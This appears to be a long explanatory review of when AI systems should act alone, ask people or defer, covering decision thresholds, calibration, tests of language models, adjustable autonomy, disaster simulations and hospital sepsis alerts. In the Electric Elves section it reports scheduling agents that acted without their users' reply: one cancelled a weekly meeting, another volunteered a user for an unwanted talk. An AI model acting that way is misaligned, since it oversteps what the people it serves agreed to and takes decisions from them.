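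Yamin and colleagues also re-examined a test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service for consumers, by Ramaswamy and colleagues. The test used 576 written cases, 64 of them emergencies. The service recognised only about 48% of the emergencies and wrongly referred about 10% of the other cases. Yamin and colleagues found that the models they tested were good at ranking the cases by urgency, so they attribute much of the problem to an implicit preference for avoiding unnecessary referrals. When they told GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind the service, that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary referrals.

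That result supports stating how serious each kind of error is, but a badly placed threshold doesn't easily explain it. Lowering a threshold normally produces more false alarms as well as more correct referrals. An improvement without more false alarms suggests that the model's original decisions did not consistently follow its own probabilities. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap for the service itself, which caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would predict at the same false-alarm rate. They could not reproduce the service exactly because the version tested is no longer available and its instructions are secret.

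Stating the costs worked better for some models than for others. GPT and DeepSeek models that used reasoning followed the requested ratios closely across most of the range. Two Claude models moved in the right direction but not far enough, and the smallest models hardly moved without reasoning. A hospital would have to write down its policy and test whether a model follows it.

This leaves open who should set the ratio. The hospital could reasonably set it publicly, with clinicians and patients involved, and give individual doctors more freedom to change how a warning appears than whether it appears. A patient's wishes should still count when there is time to ask, since some people would accept many extra scans to avoid one missed bleed and others would not.

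### When the probabilities are wrong

The rule also assumes that the software's probabilities are *calibrated*, meaning, for example, that about 20% of the patients given a 20% chance of a bleed turn out to have one. A program can rank patients perfectly and still be poorly calibrated, for instance if it doubles every patient's estimated risk.

In the clotting-test example, suppose the software estimates a 75% chance that the doctor wants the test when the true chance is 60%. It acts, because 0.75 is above the threshold of 0.71. The true expected utility is 0.76 for acting and 0.84 for asking, so the overconfident estimate has led the software to skip a question it should have asked.

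*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves a general version of this for software that can act on its own prediction or pass the decision to a person. If a wrong action is four times as bad as taking up a person's time, the software should act when its chance of being right is at least 75%. If it overestimates that chance by ten percentage points, it will start acting when the true chance is only 65%. The expected loss rises with the size of the bias in either direction, because an underconfident system hands people decisions it could have made itself.

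They then tested eight language models on tasks such as predicting hotel cancellations and loan approvals. The models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition, or 66%. The threshold at which a model switched from mostly passing decisions on to mostly acting ranged from about 53% accuracy to over 100%. A threshold above 100% means that, on the fitted trend, the model would usually pass the decision on even if its prediction was certain to be right. Models from the same family differed widely. The tasks weren't medical, but the results are good reason for a hospital not to assume that a new version of a model will keep the old one's threshold.

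A hospital can correct the probabilities using past cases whose outcomes it knows. It can also leave the probabilities as they are and choose the cut-off that would have led to the least total harm in those cases. Either method may fail when the patients change. Derner cites research in which corrections fitted in one domain worsened calibration in about a third of transfers to another.

The probabilities also have to be fine-grained enough to be useful. Derner found that small language models often gave the same answer all ten times, so counting the answers as votes produced probabilities near 0 or 1, with little in between. For two of the six model configurations, a method that relied on votes alone never executed a clear instruction. Adding graded scores for ambiguity and risk solved this, but required 11 model responses for each decision, which could be too slow in an emergency.

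### Can language models judge when to step in?

To apply the rule, a language model has to keep its estimate of the facts separate from the stakes. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* with six small models of the kind a hospital might run on its own computers. One case described a student who might drop out. The penalty was 100 for unnecessary support and 1,000 for a missed dropout, so a model should have offered support whenever it put the risk of dropout above about 9%.

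When the models answered without reasoning first, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had just given. Their probabilities also changed when the researchers introduced the costs, although the facts about the student had not. In some cases the researchers withheld a cost that the decision required, and the models correctly identified what was missing, or that nothing was, only 11–43% of the time.

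Training helped considerably. The best arrangement used one model to check whether the costs were complete and another to make the decision. With it, five of the six models handled 88–99% of cases correctly from start to finish. A decision counted as correct if it was consistent with the model's own probability, so a trained model could score well and still be wrong about the patient.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also found that reasoning made models more responsive to penalties. When they specified that a mistake carried four times the penalty of asking a person, one small Qwen model's share of correct choices rose only from 62.0% to 63.9%. Adding reasoning raised it to 78.8%. GPT-5-mini's share rose from 64.7% to 75.8% with the penalties alone and to 87.1% with more reasoning. After further training, the Qwen model chose correctly almost every time, but its prompts included the likely accuracy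 of its prediction. Without that figure, the model generated a made-up one and its score fell to about 84%. Clinical software rarely has such a figure for an individual patient.

A system making a diagnosis also has to decide whether to ask for more evidence. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026) gives language models psychiatric cases a piece at a time and compares when they make a diagnosis with the earliest point at which experts thought there was enough information. When the models weren't told they could hold back, they made the vast majority of their diagnoses too early, and they often failed to ask for clarification when they needed it. Telling them they could hold back delayed their diagnoses and brought their timing closer to the experts'.

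Models also differ in when they ask for more information. Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, tested three models on 50 synthetic patients, each with a quarter, half, three-quarters and then all of the evidence revealed. The models could give a diagnosis, ask for one more item of evidence or pass the case to a clinician. At least two of them chose different actions in 137 of the 200 situations. With all the evidence revealed, Gemini gave a diagnosis in 92% of cases, while Qwen asked for more evidence in half of them.

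Qwen's extra questions weren't necessarily mistakes, because the prompt didn't reveal that the file was complete and a real doctor might still have ordered another test. The prompt also gave no costs, so the models may have made different trade-offs. Qwen gave a diagnosis in 68% of cases when it received the item it had chosen, against 57% when it received a random one. This difference was of borderline significance, and choosing the item did not reliably increase the share of correct diagnoses, so asking may have made Qwen more willing to decide without telling it anything useful.

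Timing causes problems even when a message's content is good. In *When Should AI Chime In?* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), small groups planned trips or discussed research in a typed chat. The participants then wrote messages that could have helped them and marked when each should have appeared. Fifteen models received the same messages and had to choose when each should appear.

Given the complete transcript, the models on average chose, in 57.8% of cases, a moment that at least one participant considered ideal. This fell to 19.0% when they saw the chat one turn at a time, as they would in real use. In that live task, they spoke before anyone's acceptable period had begun in 46.4% of cases and after everyone's had ended in 1.0%. Outsiders who did the same task did slightly better, choosing an ideal moment in 23.7% of cases and speaking too early in 39.7%. The best model configuration chose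 an ideal moment in 32.8% of cases, so some models may match or exceed these outsiders.

Part of the error may come from the test itself. It required a yes or no after every turn and ended at the first yes, so a model with a slight bias towards speaking had many chances to speak too early. But the models' written reasoning also treated relevance as a sufficient reason to speak, whereas Horvitz's approach also requires a comparison with waiting. About 93% of their justifications for speaking cited the message's relevance, and only 0.14% addressed whether a later moment might be better.

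These chats were about holidays and research, where an early remark was mostly a distraction. A warning about a drug can be useful well before the doctor reaches the prescription, but not after the injection. A test for clinical software would therefore need to penalise late warnings more heavily than early ones.

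## How does control pass between people and machines in an emergency?

Horvitz's thresholds can lead a system to ask a person, but they don't cover what it should do if nobody answers. A fire commander may be talking on another radio channel, or the link may be down. The system then has to keep waiting, act by itself or try somebody else.

A *transfer of control* passes a decision or task between a person and a machine, in either direction. A design has *adjustable autonomy* if the machine's freedom to act alone can change during the task.

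### Levels of automation

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remotely controlled undersea vehicles, proposed a ten-level scale of how much a computer does and how much it leaves to a person. For software that assigns fire engines to fires, the levels would be roughly these:

1. The software gives no help, and the commander assigns every engine.
2. It lists all the possible assignments.
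3. It narrows the list to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out its recommendation if the commander approves.
6. It carries out its recommendation unless the commander vetoes it within a set time.
7. It acts and then informs the commander.
8. It acts and informs the commander only if she asks.
9. It acts and decides for itself whether to inform her.
10. It decides everything and ignores her.

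The difference between level 5 and level 6 matters most when the commander is too busy to respond, because the engine then stays where it is at level 5 but leaves at level 6.

In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens refined the scale by applying it separately to four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. In *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) still treat the ten-level scale as the standard example, and they also note that it can be applied to each function separately.

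A wildfire system, for example, could scan cameras for smoke all night and predict the fire's spread without human approval. It could then recommend an evacuation zone, but an official would give the order. The system would be near the top of the scale for sensing, at level 4 for advice and at level 1 for action.

A person who makes the final decision may not control the outcome, because she depends on the information that reaches her. If the software leaves a small fire off the map, the official won't know to order an evacuation around it.

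### Who changes the level?

A machine's freedom to act can also change during an emergency. *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (Hussein and Abbass, 2018) reviews work on people directing groups of robots and classifies designs by who makes this change. In an *adaptable* system, the person makes it. For example, a commander might press a button that lets search drones choose their own routes. In an *adaptive* system, the machine makes it, so the drones might start choosing their own routes when the radio link weakens. In a *mixed-initiative* system, the person and the machine decide together. In this classification, the term covers only changes to the machine's autonomy.

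Adaptable systems give the person the extra job of setting the machine's level of authority, often when she is already busy. Adaptive systems avoid this but let the machine set its own level. Hussein and Abbass describe a compromise in which the person normally sets the level and the machine may change it only in special circumstances, such as when time is very short.

They also distinguish between what a machine can do and what people allow it to do. A machine given too much freedom for its ability will make mistakes that nobody is checking for, while too little freedom leaves some of its ability unused. The right amount can change within minutes, for example when a drone that navigates well in clear air enters smoke, where it may get lost.

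### Asking, waiting and buying time

Many early designs chose only once between acting and asking. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) showed that this approach could fail badly, using the example of the Electric Elves, software assistants that their research group at the University of Southern California used every day. Each person had an assistant called Friday, which rescheduled meetings, volunteered its user for presentations and ordered lunch.

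The first version of Friday learned from examples when to act and when to ask its user. When it asked, it waited indefinitely for an answer while the other people sat in the meeting room. The researchers added a five-minute limit, after which Friday acted on its own. One copy of Friday then cancelled the group's weekly research meeting because its user hadn't replied in time. Another volunteered its user for a presentation he didn't want to give. A third delayed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

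Scerri and colleagues replaced the single choice with a *transfer-of-control strategy*, a planned sequence of steps that ends when a person or agent makes the decision. In their notation, H gives the decision to a human, A lets the software agent make it, and D changes the team's arrangements to gain time. Under H(5)A, the agent asks the person, waits up to five minutes and then acts. Under HDA, it asks, postpones the task if there is no answer and eventually acts. A strategy can also pass the decision from one person to another.

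To compare strategies, the software needs four kinds of estimate:

- how good each party's decision is likely to be
- how likely each party is to reply by a given time
- how much harm the delay does
- how much time a change of plan would buy, and at what cost.

The value of a decision made at time t is its quality minus the harm done by waiting until t. The software averages this value over the times when a reply might arrive and picks the strategy with the highest average.

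### How long should the machine wait?

Suppose software has to decide whether to send the last free fire engine to a report of smoke. The commander's decision is worth 1 on average and the software's 0.7. Her replies arrive at a constant rate of 0.2 a minute, so the average reply takes five minutes. Waiting t minutes reduces the decision's value by 0.005t², which is small at first but reaches 0.18 after six minutes and 0.5 after ten.

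If she hasn't replied yet, a little more waiting gives her a chance to replace a decision worth 0.7 with one worth 1. The expected gain is 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.06 a minute. Meanwhile the cost of waiting is rising by 0.01t a minute. The software should wait until the two are equal:

0.3 × 0.2 = 0.01t

t = 6 minutes

The best strategy is therefore H(6)A. The commander has about a 70% chance of replying within the six minutes. On average the strategy is worth about 0.83, compared with 0.70 for acting at once and 0.75 for waiting until the commander replies.

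How long the software should wait for the commander depends heavily on the situation. If she has left her vehicle and takes an hour to reply on average, the software should wait only 30 seconds. If she replies as quickly as before but the software's own decision is worth only 0.1, it should wait 18 minutes. In that case, a fixed five-minute limit would be worth about 0.60 instead of 0.76.

Friday had a similar problem. No single time limit could suit all of its cases, because users took about five minutes to reply at their desks and an hour on a handheld device. For some meetings, Scerri and colleagues rated the quality of the user's decision about ten times as high as Friday's.

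#### When waiting costs a fixed amount

The six-minute limit exists only because waiting becomes more harmful as time passes. If every minute of waiting did the same harm, the software would have no reason to wait a while and then act. The expected gain from waiting is 0.06 a minute, so if the harm were 0.04 a minute, the software should keep waiting, however long it had already waited. If the harm were 0.08, it should act at once. At exactly 0.06, waiting and acting would be equally good.

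Scerri and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the harm from waiting doesn't accelerate and the chance of a reply stays constant, an agent that has given a person control should leave it with her.

It is questionable to assume that the chance of a reply stays constant in an emergency. That would mean that after 20 minutes of silence the commander is as likely to answer in the next minute as she was at the start. A long silence suggests that her radio has failed or that she is hurt. The chance of a reply then falls as time passes, and a time limit can make sense even if each minute of waiting does the same harm.

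#### When to buy time

The software may be able to reduce the harm from waiting by moving the fire engine to a junction near both the smoke and the main fire, so that a later decision would lose less time. Suppose the commander hasn't replied after six minutes, and moving the engine has the same effect as setting the clock back to zero. Waiting another six minutes is then worth about 0.125 more than acting immediately, so the software should move the engine if the move itself loses less value than that.

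In the example that Scerri and colleagues analyse, a delay helps most when the chance of a reply is neither very high nor very low. Extra time makes little difference if the person is about to answer anyway or can't be reached. They also show that the best number of delays depends on the situation. In the Electric Elves, each further delay annoyed people more, and the new version of Friday could not postpone a meeting more than three times.

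Ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. Most users had about half of their meetings delayed, and the software agent, called Friday, usually made at least half of those delays by itself. Scerri and colleagues judge that the agent "consistently made sensible" decisions about when to take or give up control. Studies in this field rarely cover several months of real use, but the worst outcome in this one was a missed meeting.

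The users also wanted to overrule the calculation in advance. Scerri and colleagues let them forbid or require particular actions, and some users stopped the Friday software agent from moving meetings to lunchtime. An ambulance service could similarly prevent its software from cancelling a vehicle without a person's agreement, however high the software's confidence score.

### Learning to defer

A transfer-of-control strategy needs an estimate of who would make the better decision. *Learning to defer* is a way to get this estimate from past cases. Developers train a model to make predictions and, at the same time, to choose which cases to hand to a person. The training data include the correct answer for each case and what people decided.

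During training, the model pays a penalty if it keeps a case and gets it wrong. If it hands the case over, it pays when the person gets it wrong, plus a small charge for her time. Let m be the model's chance of being right about a particular case, h the person's chance and c the charge, measured on the same scale. The model should hand the case over when:

h − c > m

Learning to defer takes into account how well a person would do on a case, whereas a rule based on the model's confidence alone hands over every case in which the model is unsure. Suppose a model sorts aerial photographs of houses into damaged and undamaged, and is 70% likely to be right about both a flooded house and a burnt one. People are right about 90% of such floods but only 60% of such fires. The confidence rule would treat the two photographs alike. With a penalty of 0.05 for each handover, a model that has learned to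 defer would hand over the flooded house and keep the burnt one, because a person would probably do worse than the model on the fire.

Training the two parts together also lets the model concentrate on the cases it will keep, instead of improving on cases that people already handle well.

The method depends on people continuing to perform as they did in the training data. They may do worse when they receive only the hardest photographs, or when the model sends 200 in an hour. A model trained on an experienced team's decisions may also hand too many photographs to a new recruit. These problems are harder to correct in disasters, because disasters are rare and the right answer may not be known for weeks.

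The simple form of the rule also leaves out the time a handover takes. It identifies who is better at the decision, but not whether that person will answer in time. An emergency system would need to combine it with a rule for how long to wait.

### Why is it hard to take control back?

Scerri and colleagues designed Friday's decision method on the assumption that a user who replied would be right. That is reasonable when someone is deciding whether she will be late for a meeting, but much less reasonable when she has been watching a machine run a search for two hours and suddenly has to take over.

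Hussein and Abbass describe the *out-of-the-loop* problem, in which people with too little to do become observers and are less able to step in when the machine fails. They lose *situational awareness*, which Mica Endsley's widely used definition divides into three levels: noticing the relevant facts, understanding what they mean together and predicting what will happen next. A commander who takes over a drone search may see where the drones are at a glance. She also needs to work out which areas they have missed and which drones will run out of power before they can get back.

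Hussein and Abbass cite an experiment in which people preferred highly autonomous robot teammates but knew less about what the team was doing as autonomy increased. Too much work also reduces awareness, so giving the commander constant small tasks would not solve the problem. People can also take a long time to regain their grasp of the main task after an interruption.

People may also fail to take control when they should. In another experiment that Hussein and Abbass cite, people in a simulated emergency evacuation followed a robot's instructions even when it led them to the exit by a roundabout route, though they were free to ignore it at any time.

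The time available limits what any handover can achieve. Suppose a commander needs 20 seconds to notice an alarm, 90 to understand the situation and 30 to decide. If a wind change will endanger a crew within two minutes, she cannot decide in time. The machine has to involve her earlier or take a safe step itself, such as telling the crew to withdraw while she assesses the situation.

Mirsky and colleagues argue that current AI agents built on language models cannot escalate effectively to a person who lacks the context, time or expertise to respond, and that frequent requests for approval are themselves a burden. An agent may also have started several actions before it escalates, so a commander who takes over needs to know which orders have gone out and which she can still cancel.

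It is hard to measure how much awareness people lose in real emergencies. In a standard test, researchers pause a simulation at random moments and ask the person what is happening. A real emergency cannot be paused, and the correct answers may not be known at the time. Evidence about regaining control therefore comes mainly from simulations.

### The DEFACTO fire experiments

*The DEFACTO System* (Schurr, Marecki and colleagues, 2005) describes a prototype for training incident commanders, the people in charge at a major fire. It was built around a scenario that worried the Los Angeles fire department, in which a missile brings down an airliner and starts fires across a city. The department's existing exercises used a projected photograph of the disaster, and off-duty firefighters played their parts over the radio from the back of the room. DEFACTO replaced these firefighters with software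 agents, one for each simulated fire engine.

Three volunteers each tried to save as many buildings as possible with 4, 6 or 10 engines. The researchers compared four ways of sharing control:

- **Agents only:** the agents assigned all the engines to fires.
- **Person only:** the volunteer assigned them all.
- **Agent first:** each agent tried to deal with a task and passed it to the volunteer if it couldn't do so immediately.
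- **Team first:** a task went to the volunteer only after the whole team of agents had failed to take it.

Each volunteer completed 27 runs of 15 minutes, three for every combination of team size and method that involved a person. Including preparation, this took each volunteer about nine hours.

With four engines, the methods that involved a person generally saved more buildings than the agents did alone. With ten, the agents alone beat every other method for two of the three volunteers. Some of the same researchers had earlier concluded that human involvement always helped.

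Agents working alone saved more buildings with six engines than with four, but when two of the volunteers shared control with them, the two extra engines led to fewer buildings being saved. Performance recovered with ten engines.

#### Why did more engines save fewer buildings?

Schurr and colleagues report that the volunteers gave a similar number of orders with six engines as with four, but sent fewer engines to each fire on average when they had six. Several engines put out a fire faster than one, so the volunteers had probably spread them across too many fires.

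This explanation is plausible, but the researchers' figures don't fit it completely. In three of the four cases where performance fell, the number of orders hardly changed or rose slightly. In the fourth, when one volunteer used the team-first method, the number dropped from 116 to 58, which may partly explain why that person saved fewer buildings.

*The Future of Disaster Response*, a companion paper by Schurr, Marecki and colleagues, models the broader pattern. In the model, a person makes better decisions than the agents but starts later and can direct only a limited number of engines. If an engine contributes 1 when a person directs it and 0.7 when an agent does, then, leaving out the delay, a person with four engines achieves 4 and the agents achieve 2.8. With ten engines, a person who can direct at most six achieves only 6, while the agents achieve 7. Under these assumptions, the agents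 do better once there are nine or more engines.

The model explains the agents' advantage in large teams. However, it predicts that a person's contribution will level off as the team grows, so it does not explain the fall at six engines and the recovery at ten.

Schurr and colleagues suggest testing a commander with a few engines and using the result to choose a method for a larger team. A good result with four engines would not have predicted the drop at six, so a safer test would use the number of engines the commander is likely to have.

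#### How far do the results go?

Three volunteers are too few to establish how often people make a team worse. Each person did only three runs per condition, and the fires always started in the same places, so practice may have affected the results. The papers don't describe the volunteers as fire commanders. The experiment does show that adding a person can reduce performance in this simulation, so it doesn't always help.

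The researchers also turned off one of DEFACTO's main features, a three-dimensional view meant to help commanders understand the scene, so that differences in the volunteers' ability to navigate wouldn't affect the comparison. In a separate test, 20 people who knew the university campus took an average of 17.1 seconds to find a building in the three-dimensional view and 29.3 seconds on a flat map. They also assigned engines to two burning buildings using the map, and 90% changed their assignments after seeing the buildings in three dimensions. The test didn't measure whether the new assignments were better.

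Fire and police officials in Los Angeles responded positively to demonstrations of DEFACTO, which suggests that they found the scenario realistic and useful. Their response doesn't show whether commanders trained on DEFACTO handled real fires better.

### Other simulations and the field

The human-agent collectives project, a British research programme, studied teams in which people and software could each take the lead at different times. In one set of trials, players of the game AtomicOrchid moved around a real place to deal with simulated disaster tasks, and a planning program assigned tasks when players asked for them. Teams with the program completed more tasks and worked more efficiently than teams that organised everything themselves. The human commanders gradually took on a more supervisory role.

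These trials were more realistic than DEFACTO in one respect, because the players had to walk to their tasks and communicate while moving, but they faced no real danger. The result fits the idea that people do better when they can request a plan than when they have to approve everything, although the quality of the plans may also explain it.

A more recent simulation reports much larger benefits. Melih, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Machine Social Hybrid Intelligence*, describe a chemical spill in a city, which three experts managed with five AI agents. In their system, software suggested who should do each task, and any of the experts could reject a task, pass it on or take it over from an agent. They compared this with three alternatives:

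| Who managed the spill | Average simulated casualties |
|---|---|
| Experts without AI | 185.4 |
| AI agents without further human input | 240.1 |
| AI agents, with one expert accepting or rejecting whole plans | 112.9 |
| Experts and AI agents sharing tasks | 31.5 |

These numbers deserve little weight. The account of how each group reacted to a surprise explosion refers to a figure that the paper labels a "placeholder", which raises doubts about how complete the work was. The researchers recruited only six experts but report averages over 20 runs in each condition, so the same people must have taken part repeatedly, and the teams of three were not independent.

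The comparison also favours the new system because the agents had to start again whenever the expert in the accept-or-reject group turned down a plan. Letting the expert change even one part of the plan might have narrowed the gap. The simulation suggests that approving whole plans can create a bottleneck, but it doesn't reliably estimate how many lives another design would save.

There is much less evidence from the field. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence Technologies in Crisis Response* (Khalil, Abdel-Aziz and colleagues, 2008) reports that responders used small tracked robots to search for victims under the rubble of the World Trade Center, and later used a robotic helicopter after Hurricane Katrina and a robotic boat after Hurricane Wilma. These deployments show that machines can reach places that are dangerous for people. The paper gives no results on how often control passed between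 people and robots, or on whether a different way of sharing control would have found more survivors. It also lists DEFACTO among crisis-response systems, but that system's published results come from simulated fires.

None of this work establishes which systems disaster agencies were using in 2025 and 2026, or how much freedom they gave them. Mirsky and colleagues still say only that transfer-of-control strategies "could govern" modern AI agents. The older models would also have to cover whether an action is reversible, what the agent has permission to do and whether a suitable person is available.

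An agency could start collecting the missing evidence without giving a machine any new authority. During exercises and real incidents, it could record when software prompted a person for a decision, how long the person took to reply and what changed in the meantime. Measurements from those records would replace the assumed reply rate and harm from waiting in the fire-engine example.

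## When do automatic alerts help clinicians?

Hospitals have many of the records that disaster agencies lack. Their software can log when an alert appeared, who acknowledged it and what staff ordered next. Researchers have also compared deaths among patients whose staff saw alerts with deaths among patients whose staff did not. The results differ widely, and few studies were designed to explain why.

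### From patient record to treatment

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. Early treatment can save lives, so sepsis is a common target for *predictive alerts*, which estimate the risk that a patient has a condition or will develop it. *Rule-based alerts* are simpler and appear whenever a patient meets fixed criteria, such as fast breathing and low blood pressure together.

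Suppose a man in hospital with pneumonia is developing sepsis. Nurses enter his breathing rate and blood pressure in his record, and the laboratory adds his blood results. If a result is missing, sepsis prediction software may not have enough data to assess his risk. Version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals use, cannot give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the model at four US health systems and had to leave out 10% to 30% of sepsis cases for this reason.

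The model recalculates a risk score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and an alert appears when the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold reduces the chance that the man's sepsis goes unnoticed, but if it is too low, his alert may be lost among dozens of false ones.

An alert has to reach someone who can act on it. If a patient needs antibiotics, for example, the surgeon may be operating and the bedside nurse may not be allowed to prescribe them. Whoever receives the alert must examine the patient, conclude that the alert is right and start treatment early enough to help. A correct alert adds nothing if a doctor has already ordered the antibiotics.

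Losses compound at each step. Suppose that, of 100 patients with sepsis, 90 have complete enough records, and the score passes the threshold for 60% of those, which leaves 54. If staff respond in time to 70% of the alerts, and half of the responses change the treatment, about 19 patients receive different care because of the alert. Many of them would have survived anyway, so researchers need very large trials to detect any effect on deaths.

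### Why most alerts are false alarms

If a condition is rare, even a fairly accurate alert is usually wrong when it fires. In another illustrative example, 20 out of 1,000 patients have a condition. The alert has a *sensitivity* of 80%, meaning it detects 80% of the patients who have the condition. Its *specificity* is 90%, meaning it doesn't fire for 90% of the patients who don't have it.

Correct alerts: 20 × 0.80 = 16

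False alarms: 980 × 0.10 = 98

Positive predictive value: 16 / (16 + 98) = 14%

The software classifies about 90% of the patients correctly, yet six out of seven alerts are false because the *base rate*, the share of patients who have the condition, is low. If 100 of the 1,000 patients had it, the same software would find 80 of them and raise 90 false alarms, so 47% of its alerts would be correct.

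With only 20 cases, better sensitivity raises the positive predictive value only slightly. Finding all 20 would raise it from 14% to 17%, whereas raising the specificity to 95% would halve the false alarms and increase the predictive value to 25%.

An alert that is usually wrong may still be worth having. By Horvitz's rule, a correct alert here has to do about six times as much good as a false one does harm to justify the system. That is plausible if a false alarm leads to a quick look at the patient, but less plausible if it leads to a course of antibiotics.

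The positive predictive value also depends on how soon the illness has to appear for the alert to count as correct. Wong and colleagues calculated that staff would have to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis that began within 12 hours, but only four to eight to find one that began at any point in the hospital stay. An alert like this may be good enough for putting a patient on a watchlist but not for starting treatment at once.

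### Alert fatigue and overrides

*Alert fatigue* is the tendency to pay less attention to alerts after receiving too many false or unhelpful ones. *Transforming clinical data into wisdom*, an article for nurse leaders, describes how sepsis alerts interrupt nurses about patients who clearly aren't at risk, until the nurses tire of them. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a commentary, reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of alerts from the Epic model in 2023. It attributes the low rate to fatigue and workload as well as to the model's errors.

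Hospitals can reduce the number of alerts by silencing repeats. Wong and colleagues simulated a rule that silenced further alerts about a patient for eight hours after each one. The rule greatly reduced the number of alerts, but their positive predictive value stayed low.

A high override rate doesn't show that clinicians are ignoring good advice. Suppose a doctor receives the 114 alerts in the example above, dismisses the 98 false alarms and acts on the 16 correct alerts. She has made no mistakes, but her override rate is 86%. A colleague who dismisses all 16 correct alerts and 82 of the false alarms has the same override rate but has missed every ill patient. To tell the two doctors apart, a hospital would have to review the patients' records and check whether each alert was correct, whether the doctor already knew about the problem and whether acting would have helped.

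Acknowledgements are also hard to interpret. Critical Care Reviews, which summarises intensive care trials, reports figures from SCREEN, a trial of sepsis alerts in Saudi Arabia. On wards where staff could see the alerts, nurses acknowledged them for 73% of the patients who triggered one. Yet staff measured blood lactate, which helps them assess sepsis, within 12 hours for only 14% of these patients, compared with 10% on wards where the alerts ran silently.

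### Warning doctors about what they already suspect

Epic, a company that makes hospital record systems, released version 1 of its sepsis model in 2018. An independent validation in 2021 found that the model detected only 33% of sepsis cases and that 12% of its alerts were correct, according to the review *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*.

Researchers often use the *AUROC* to measure how well a model ranks patients. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites values from 0.47 to 0.83 in different validations of version 1.

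Wong and colleagues think one cause may have been that version 1 used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that the model was 87% accurate overall but less accurate early on, when a warning could have been most useful. Its accuracy was 63% on data from before clinicians suspected sepsis and 53% on data from before they ordered a blood culture.

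Epic released version 2 in 2022, and hospitals can adjust it using data from their own past patients. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, although more than 100 still had version 1. Wong and colleagues compared the versions on 227,091 hospital visits between 2023 and 2025. Version 2 did better at all four health systems, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1. The table shows version 2's results when the researchers set the threshold to detect 60% of cases.

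| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Threshold score | Correct alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The model ranked patients best at MetroHealth, but a larger share of its alerts was correct in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common. The thresholds also differed so much that a hospital could miss many cases by copying another's. Testing a model on local patients first is safer. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation did this with a model that predicts deterioration in the next 12 hours, checking its output throughout 2024 before it went live in May 2025.

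Version 2 also depended less on doctors' suspicions. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before clinicians first ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the AUROC was still between 0.80 and 0.90. In the cases version 2 detected, its score typically passed the threshold 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that first order, depending on the health system.

These figures may be somewhat too favourable. The researchers counted a case as sepsis only if staff had taken a culture and given antibiotics. Because staff could see the alerts, an alert might have prompted the orders that made it count as correct. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the switch to version 2, which suggests that this effect was not large. They did not study whether the new version reduced deaths.

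### Do patients do better when staff respond quickly?

Some of the best-known evidence linking sepsis alerts to survival comes from the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, an interview study with 20 clinicians at a community hospital, describes the rule-based alert the hospital used before TREWS. That earlier alert popped up whenever a patient met at least two criteria for inflammation and one for organ damage.

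Adams and colleagues studied TREWS at five hospitals, where it monitored more than 590,000 patients. They focused on 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. If a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, the patient's risk of dying in hospital was 3.3 percentage points lower than if nobody did, after adjustment for how ill the patients were.

*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* calls this study a trial, but the researchers did not assign anyone at random. All 6,877 patients had an alert, so the study compares patients whose alerts were confirmed promptly with those whose alerts were confirmed late or not at all. It doesn't compare care with and without TREWS. A well-staffed ward might confirm alerts sooner and also give better care in other ways. The result is consistent with TREWS saving lives but can't establish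 that it did.

TREWS has since become a regulated product. In April 2026 the US regulator, the FDA (2026), cleared a sepsis flag from Bayesian Health, which sells the system. The flag uses 115 items from the patient's record and covers adults in acute care whether or not anyone suspects sepsis. The FDA cleared it as substantially equivalent to an earlier device, which makes a single prediction for patients whose doctors already suspect sepsis and have ordered a blood culture. A device can meet this legal standard for sale without a trial showing that fewer patients die.

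Other observational studies have similar problems. At Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, researchers compared patients whose teams received the software's deterioration alerts with patients whose alerts were generated but not sent. HospiMedica's *AI-Generated Real-Time Alerts for Declining Health Speeds Up Treatment* reports that the first group was 43% more likely to receive escalated care and significantly less likely to die. The study covered 2,740 patients in four units but wasn't randomised, so differences between the groups may explain part of the result.

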